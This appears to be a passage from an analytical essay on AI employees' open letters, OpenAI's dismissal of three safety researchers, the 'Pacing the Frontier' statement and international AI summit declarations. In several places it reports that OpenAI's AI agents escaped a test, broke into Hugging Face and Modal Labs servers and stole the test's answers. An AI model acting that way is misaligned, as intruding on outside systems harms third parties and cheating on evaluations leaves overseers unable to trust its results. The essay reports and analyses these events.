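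If this is right, a letter now needs more signatures to succeed. A company that can manage with fewer engineers can also tolerate losing more of them, and an employee who would struggle to find another job needs more colleagues to join her before she will risk signing. Both changes make letters less likely to work, even if just as many people agree with them.

Leading AI researchers were probably still hard to replace in 2026, and some of the senior people who signed the April letter were among them. Their scarcity gave them little power over Google because they did not threaten to leave together. OpenAI's staff made that threat in 2023, when they had jobs available at another company. Even a signature from someone very hard to replace puts less pressure on a company that expects her to stay whatever it decides.

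Google also had more to lose by giving way in 2026. In 2018 it lost one small contract. In 2026 it would have given up its place in the military's classified networks and might have faced the same treatment as Anthropic. This difference alone could explain why Google gave way only the first time, even if its workers had just as much power the second time. Google had also removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025, a year before the first of the two letters, so its leaders had probably already changed their minds about military work.

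The OpenAI letter of 2023 is the clearest success, but its signers also had the most powerful allies. To measure the effect of the number of signers alone, we would need a case in which most of a company's staff opposed something that its executives and investors all wanted, and none of the five letters is such a case.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which employees of rival AI companies used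 in their joint statement that July.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons.

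The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied having leaked a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Each also answered a more particular suspicion:

- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and the letter says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation.
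- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He said that senior people at OpenAI supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

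Later that month, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

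Disappearing messages are common among people who care about privacy, but they remove the evidence that could settle the matter. OpenAI has not published what it found, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true. If the company was still writing its rules, the researchers and OpenAI may have sincerely disagreed about whether the researchers were following them.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could make it harder for the remaining staff to coordinate, because they were public. An employee who was not frightened herself could assume that her colleagues had all heard the news and that some would now be unwilling to sign anything, so she might stay silent too. The lack of specific reasons makes this worse, because a clear rule would worry only people close to breaking it. Korbak and colleagues complained that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where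 the line is", and asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

They also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is plausible but hard to check, since frightened employees are unlikely to talk to a reporter. Wang urged the staff to "take a stand", warning that otherwise the three would not be the last. OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

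On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and gave the company until 13 November to reply.

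## The July 2026 statement by employees of rival AI companies

About two months before OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) with more than a thousand other employees of competing AI companies. The statement, published on 28 July, was addressed to the US government and contained no requests to the signers' employers. OpenAI endorsed it, so the company is unlikely to have dismissed them for signing it.

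The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. They said progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signers asked the government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning the most advanced AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

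A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models had stolen the answers to the security test they were taking, and that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the incident "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the statement. The incident probably brought in some signatures, but the idea was older, since Anthropic had called on 4 June for a global mechanism for pausing AI development.

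### Who signed

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quoted estimates by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by that evening. Trask's counts are slightly higher than those in the copy.

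| Company | Signers in the copy | Trask's count | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

These shares are rough, especially for Google DeepMind. The signers in that row work across Google, including its cloud business, but the staff figure appears to cover only DeepMind, so the true share is probably lower.

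Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed with several of his co-founders. The named signers did not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, or anyone from Elon Musk's xAI.

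Altman supported the statement. According to Axios, he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, so their employees could sign without defying managers, which may help explain why Anthropic's share was so high. About a quarter of the signers were anonymous, compared with about half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided". Each anonymous entry still listed an employer, so readers could count supporters at a company without learning who they were.

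The list grew slowly after the first day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave a total of 1,324 signatures on 2 August, up 17% in five days, whereas signatures on the February letter had roughly tripled in two. The organisers had probably collected most of the names before publishing. This avoids showing a short list, which can discourage people who agree, but it also means that few people signed because they had seen the published names. Colleagues may still have told each other privately that they were signing.

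### What the signers wanted to show

Some signers explained their decision much as Chwe would have. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at the various companies in the United States and China could see that everyone else also wanted to slow AI down. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown, and thought it valuable to show broad agreement.

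Schulman's claim is more modest than Klingner's and fits the text better. The signers agreed that the world might need a way to slow down, but not that it needed to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not believe the current pace was dangerous. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Anyone who took the number of signers as the number of people who wanted a slowdown would have overestimated support for one. The four companies with the most signers were all American, so readers could learn very little from the list about opinion in Chinese companies.

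Only a handful of the 70 public comments on the first day mentioned showing agreement. Most gave reasons for worrying about AI, and several expressed doubts about the remedy:

- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one in a crisis.
- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted", since he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, and distrusted governments with such powerful technology.
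- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in too few hands.
- Lauren Deason of Meta said that people would need much more clarity about what pacing meant.

Deason had a point, because the signers meant very different things by the statement. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Both could sincerely sign the request, but they might disagree completely about when and how to use the tools.

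### How much a broad statement can say

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thought this breadth was the statement's great strength. The organisers had asked for preparation instead of action, chosen "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", and avoided saying how bad the worst outcome might be. He argued that they could not have said much more without losing important signers.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about extinction from AI, was glad the statement existed but thought it far too soft. He objected to its opening, which says that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He wrote that engineers who feared a bridge might collapse would not begin by saying it could make commuting better. He also thought the public would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean models breaking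 out of tests, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity.

Soares wanted the text to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz preferred this version, but expected that the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the statement is for. A member of Congress who has never thought about automated AI research learns that over a thousand people who work on AI take it seriously, and can ask them for details later. An executive deciding whether to slow down needs to know what her rivals would do, and she can learn little about that from soft wording. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, yet his signature looks the same as Hadfield's. Readers who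 found the 70 comments could see how the two signers' views differed, but most signers did not leave a comment.

The list of signatories changed some people's estimates of how much support there was. Mowshowitz called it strong evidence that support was greater than he had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had already published a plan for an international slowdown, raised his probabilities of better outcomes, largely because of the statement. Both men already agreed with its content, so they were responding to the signatures. Neither worked at one of the companies, so their optimism doesn't show that anyone inside had become more willing to slow down.

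### Why don't the companies just slow down?

Some critics suspected that the signers wanted regulatory capture or were advertising the power of their products. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, suggested that such objections came partly from fear, because people would find it disturbing if the industry's own employees really believed the situation was this serious. His testimony is useful evidence about the people he knows, but it cannot rule out that companies endorsed the statement for commercial reasons or will later lobby for rules that favour them.

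David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made a different objection in September, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said their motive was selfish, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, rivals have more reason to believe that the two men's companies want to slow down, because doing so could protect them from lawsuits.

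Whether it makes sense for a company to slow down alone depends on the payoffs. Suppose two companies have payoffs like Ana and Ben's, so that each gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. The signers' remark about competitive pressure concerns only the payoff for slowing down alone. To tell whether the companies face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, we also need to know what a company gets by racing while its rival slows down.

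If racing while the other company slows down is worth 2, the companies have a coordination problem. Each will slow down if it is confident enough that the other will, so public statements could help, especially if each company could check what the other was training. If racing alone is worth 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody would have to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would reduce the 4 to 2 and leave them with a coordination problem. The signers' two kinds of tools roughly match these needs, since technical tools could let companies check on each other and governance tools could penalise those that cheat.

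Axios called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It described everyone as possibly safer slowing together and anyone who slows alone as risking defeat, but that is also true of a coordination problem. The disagreement is about how much there is to gain by racing ahead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, which suggests a very large gain. O'Callahan asked what the finish line was supposed to be, and why the winner would be able to control something far more intelligent than itself. If a runaway system would be as dangerous to its makers as to everyone else, the payoff for racing alone may be much less than 4. Persuading executives of the danger could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, and learning that their rivals agree would not help them much until then.

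The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought the danger was already great enough to make stopping worthwhile for a company even if no others stopped. For that to be true in the example, slowing alone would have to be worth more than 2 instead of 0. Irving denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and added that each one that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz didn't think the danger was that great yet, but he was much less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

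Companies can also take some precautions without an agreement. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that, as far as he knew, only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on keeping self-improving AI under control. OpenAI could move more people to this work whatever its competitors did, so Sacks's objection is fair here. The objection is weaker against a joint slowdown, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. Two signers, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentioned this obstacle.

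China makes the problem harder, because no American law can penalise a Chinese company for racing ahead at home. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination between American companies might be straightforward, and the bigger threat was an arms race between countries. O'Callahan pointed out that leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so Americans would notice if they stopped. Stopping would be a helpful warning, but a company could keep publishing older models while it trained a more powerful one in secret.

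### What politicians did with it

Two readers of Mowshowitz's first post disagreed about whether the statement could influence the government. One thought that employees' letters work by pressuring managers, and that Washington would not let international bodies control a key military technology. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that credible public signals make it politically safer for them to act. Policymakers also had other signals to weigh, such as an open letter of 24 July that Willison described. The letter, led by Microsoft, defended models that anyone can download. It had the support of 235 companies, and OpenAI later signed it, although such models could make a slowdown harder to enforce.

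The statement soon won some support in Congress. On 4 August, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said he supported it and wanted mandatory rules for AI (Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026)). Senator Bernie Sanders quoted its warning in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that month. He wrote that their top scientists had called for "a pause button", and demanded that the companies pause immediately. The signers had asked for something like a way to pause, but had not asked for a pause yet. Both politicians also cited the recent hacking incidents, so they might have called for action even without the statement.

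The statement's influence is clearest in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), for which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues spent most of a week writing proposals in response to it. They defined pacing as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a specified level of capability. They suggested that the United States might start with its own companies and seek an international agreement later. They argued that this would also slow China down, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

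On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework together, and outsiders would be able to verify that they kept to it. The legislators did not mention the July statement, but they probably borrowed its language when they wrote of initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development".

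### From a request to promises

Many of the researchers who spoke out after Jacob Coxon resigned in September had signed the July statement. Coxon had also signed it, as had Evan Hubinger, Jason Wolfe, Samuel Marks and Drake Thomas. They had been able to see each other's names for six weeks, which may have made them more willing to speak. But people who are very worried about AI are more likely both to sign a statement and to give a public warning, so the overlap alone doesn't show that signing led them to speak out.

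*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that day, took its title from the July statement and linked to it. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises, which would give its rivals better evidence than a signature.

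Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had progressed faster since about the summer and because of the Hugging Face incident. He did not say that the signatures had persuaded him or made him more confident in his rivals. The statement gave him a phrase that people at competing companies had already accepted, which probably made his plan easier for them to support. The statement's influence on his decision is uncertain.

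Altman said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for an exemption from competition law before working on safety (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). He also told Fortune that he would delay selling shares in OpenAI to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Delaying the sale is a costlier signal than signing a statement, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to training its models more slowly.

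The federal government, whose help the signers had wanted, was much less receptive. Trump said that the warnings were exaggerated, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive. Washington had already shown that it could slow individual products, but that is very different from limiting how fast everyone builds new models. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

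Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took a small step towards international cooperation in Washington in late September, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported both agreements but no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described their purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. An incident channel could help to build the trust that a joint slowdown would need. But the two governments were also negotiating over trade and military communications, and none of these accounts connects the agreement to the July statement.

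Three days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. The accord included xAI, which had been missing in July, but all six companies are American, and the July signers had asked for an international effort. The accord also followed the hacking incidents, Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' appeals, so it is impossible to tell how much the July statement contributed to it.

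By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that they disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down. Schulman had hoped in July that companies would begin designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. Sharing data helps each company see what the other is doing. But until they agree on a measure and a limit, one may decide it is time to slow down while the other sees no reason to, and neither can count on the other to stop.

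## Signing and refusing to sign AI summit declarations

The employees who signed the July 2026 statement wanted governments to work together on AI. Governments had already held four international AI summits, and each ended with a non-binding declaration. The hosts published the declarations with lists of supporters, so every government could see who had signed and knew that the others could see it too.

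An AI summit declaration commits its signatories to little, but governments can still learn from who signs it. They learn who accepts its description of the problem, so diplomats need not argue about it again. If the text mentions another meeting, they learn who is likely to attend, and a minister is more willing to travel if her counterparts will be there. They also learn which governments refuse to make even a non-binding commitment.

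A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature. Suppose half of all governments would accept a binding limit on AI if the others did, and the declaration is so mild that 95% of these willing governments and 85% of the unwilling ones sign it. About 53% of the signers are then willing, barely more than the 50% everyone assumed beforehand, but only 25% of the governments that refuse are willing. If the text were more demanding, so that 80% of the willing governments and 20% of the unwilling ones signed it, a signature would raise the estimated chance that a government is willing from 50% to 80%.

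This assumes that governments refuse to sign because a declaration is too demanding. Some may refuse because they consider it too weak, so other governments also need to know why a government refused.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The table counts only countries. The European Union also supported all five texts.

| Summit | Countries | Severe risks in the text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
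|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | "Catastrophic" harm | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 10 | None named | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 27 | Help with weapons, escape from human oversight | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | None named | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | None named | Signed | Signed | Signed |

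At Bletchley Park in England, the signers agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also resolved to cooperate on understanding these risks and to meet again in 2024 (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). American and Chinese officials could each see that the other side would accept this description of the risks in public, but they learned nothing about whether the other side would hold back its own companies.

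The ministers in Seoul were more specific, recognising that an AI system could pose severe risks by helping people to make chemical or biological weapons, by deceiving its overseers, or by copying itself without permission. According to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), they planned to identify thresholds above which such risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as 27 nations signing up to develop proposals over the coming months.

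Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley Park but were on neither Seoul list. The lists give no reasons, so a reader can't tell whether a country objected to the text or didn't sign for some other reason.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The signers praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Most of the text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signers, concerned access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries, and that the larger size made agreement much harder.

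The words "risk" and "safety" no longer appeared in the New Delhi summit's declaration. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses "voluntary" ten times, and its signers mostly "take note" of projects such as a playbook on training workers. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. China also endorsed it, although Time described the country as all but absent from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

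Nigeria and Turkey signed the declaration at Bletchley Park but not the one in New Delhi. Pakistan did not sign in New Delhi either, quite possibly because of its relations with India rather than anything in the text.

### Two refusals for different reasons

In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) explained why Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration. Britain agreed with much of it and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, but the government thought the declaration did not give "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal with harder questions about national security. PBS reported that when journalists asked whether Britain was following the United States, the prime minister's spokesman replied, "This is not about the U.S."

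The United States gave no formal reason, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on international institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he opposed an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". If both governments were sincere, Britain refused because it found the text too vague and the United States refused because it opposed parts of the text, so another government that took the two refusals to mean the same thing would have misread at least one of them.

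Even the American refusal to sign may have made the disagreement look larger than it was. DW reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also told the summit that he wanted to cut red tape, though he thought some regulation was necessary. CSIS thought Macron and Vance agreed on paying more attention to opportunities and less to risks. Other governments could learn at least as much about the American position from Vance's speech as from the refusal to sign.

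Britain's explanation for refusing to sign in 2025 looks weaker a year later, because it signed the New Delhi declaration, which is even vaguer about governance and hardly covers national security. The government may have stopped expecting much from these texts, or it may have wanted to side with the United States both times. Either way, it did not apply its earlier objections consistently.

The American signature in New Delhi is also hard to interpret. Kratsios (2026), who led the US delegation, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He also warned countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The US government then endorsed a declaration that did not commit its signatories to anything.

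Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States' signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. The change from Paris is some evidence for this, but a government that rejected all cooperation on safety could consistently have signed the same text. The United States was also using the summit to promote exports of American AI, so it had a reason to please its hosts. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) gave the declaration and the $200 billion that the summit attracted equal place in her headline.

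### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, REAIM, that deals only with responsible military uses of AI. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes how the number of governments supporting the summits' texts rose and then fell.

| Summit | Document | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
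| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The A Coruña document (REAIM, 2026) was fairly mild. It begins with what military AI can do for peace, such as keeping personnel out of danger and protecting civilians. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that it contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Governments would also share information about how they oversee such weapons, but only "where consistent with national security".

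Eighty-five countries attended, and fifty of them did not endorse the summit's declaration. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones, according to bbc.bm. RSIS gives other possible causes: the organisers had postponed the summit from 2025, relations between the United States and China had worsened, and the United States and Europe were arguing over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

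The list also grew after the summit. RSIS counted 40 endorsements later that month, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names 45 countries. So at least ten governments that had not signed at the summit had not decided against the text, and may only have needed approval from their capitals. A refusal is informative when the government has had time to sign and everybody knows it, which was truer of the United States in Paris than of a small country in A Coruña.

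The A Coruña document doesn't mention a recommendation by an international commission set up by REAIM for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This omission probably helped to attract some of the 45 signatories. Nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the document, but in 2025 every nuclear-armed country had voted against a United Nations resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, or had abstained. If the organisers had included the recommendation, they would probably have lost those three signatures but learned more from the rest.

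The texts of the general AI summits became vaguer and gained signers, while REAIM's became more concrete and had lost some signers by 2026. We would expect this if governments sign when a text requires little of them. But the comparison covers only seven summits, and politics outside the meetings changed as much as the wording did.

### What governments and companies did afterwards

Supporters of declarations hope that if many governments sign, each will expect the others to act and so be more willing to act itself. Sceptics think that hosts weaken a text until every government can sign it, so a signature shows nothing about what the signer will do. What signers did afterwards is a better test of a declaration than how many governments signed it.

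Safety institutes are the supporters' best evidence. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union said they wanted an international network of such institutes, and they later formed one. China, which had not joined that statement, announced a rough equivalent around the time of the Paris summit.

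An AI safety institute is worth more to each country when others have one, because they can share tests and results, so the founding of these institutes could be a real participation effect. But the United States announced its institute at the same summit as the Bletchley declaration, so the signatures can't have been the reason for founding it. The summit may have mattered more as a deadline, since governments want something to announce when the world's press is watching.

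Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States later renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Brookings reported in March 2026 that the center was still convening the international network of institutes. The Trump administration, which had refused to sign in Paris, was therefore continuing some of the cooperation that the Biden administration had promised in Seoul.

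The ministers promised proposals on thresholds within nine months, but the next summit's statement contained none. The promise was weak to begin with because it was worded as an "ambition", which made nobody responsible for producing the proposals.

Sixteen companies made a more definite promise in Seoul. They said they would publish, before the Paris summit, how they would measure severe risks and what they would do if a model exceeded their limits. CSIS reports that many did so, though none presented its plan at the summit. Anyone could check whether a company had published by the deadline, and a company that had not would stand out.

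Publishing a plan is easier than following it when that would hurt the company. The companies had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. Anthropic, one of those companies, dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not in February 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which did not depend on what rivals did. The same month, companies issued new commitments in New Delhi that did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts, according to Time.

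Laws provide little support for either side. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, more than two years before the first summit. South Korea passed a general law on AI in December 2024, seven months after hosting a summit, but its legislators had been discussing bills for years. President Biden issued an executive order on AI just before the Bletchley summit, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, even though the United States had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul.

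California had no seat at the summits, but its 2025 law has a closer connection to Seoul. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans much like those the companies had promised there. Many companies were already publishing such plans by then, which probably made the requirement easier to pass. If so, the companies' specific promise influenced the law more than any government's signature did.

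On this evidence, the sceptics are mostly right about the 2025 and 2026 declarations. The 2023 and 2024 texts did somewhat better, although it is hard to separate what governments did because of a text from what they already intended to do.

### Non-binding declarations in other fields

Some non-binding declarations have had large effects. In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return they agreed to a passage on human rights that they had little intention of honouring. Soviet newspapers printed the text. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had founded a group to record violations of the Act, and in 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 appealed to it.

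The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these movements helped bring down communist rule. Other causes, such as economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, make it hard to say how much they contributed, and Soviet authorities had imprisoned or exiled most of the Moscow group by 1982. The text's main effect was fairly clearly on people who had not signed it. It gave scattered critics a public standard that their own government had signed, and a series of follow-up conferences where Western governments could raise the violations.

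In 1987 the governments around the North Sea declared that they would roughly halve the amounts of certain pollutants reaching it by 1995. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, who edited a 1998 study of international environmental commitments, concluded that non-binding agreements like this one can achieve more than treaties, because governments will accept clearer and more ambitious targets when they are not legally bound. Most countries met the target for phosphorus, but they generally missed the one for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. Besides the declaration, they faced pressure after a disease killed thousands of the sea's seals in 1988 and many people blamed pollution.

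Even a declaration with a clear target can fail. The governments, companies and campaign groups that signed the New York Declaration on Forests in 2014 aimed to at least halve the loss of natural forests by 2020, but the loss increased. Brazil, which has more rainforest than any other country, had refused to sign, and its refusal was a better guide to the outcome than the long list of supporters.

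The successful declarations contained something outsiders could check and came with later meetings where those outsiders could complain. The promise companies made in Seoul to publish their plans had both. The New Delhi declaration contains no target that a signer could fail to meet.

### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host another in 2028. The summits have continued even though some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for an end to them. REAIM's future is less certain, because its third summit ended without anyone announcing a fourth.

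The theme in Geneva will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of shaping the summit and encouraging possible initiatives. The announcement mentions safe use but not a declaration. If the hosts write one, they will have to choose between a text that 90 countries can again sign and one that some of those countries would have to refuse.
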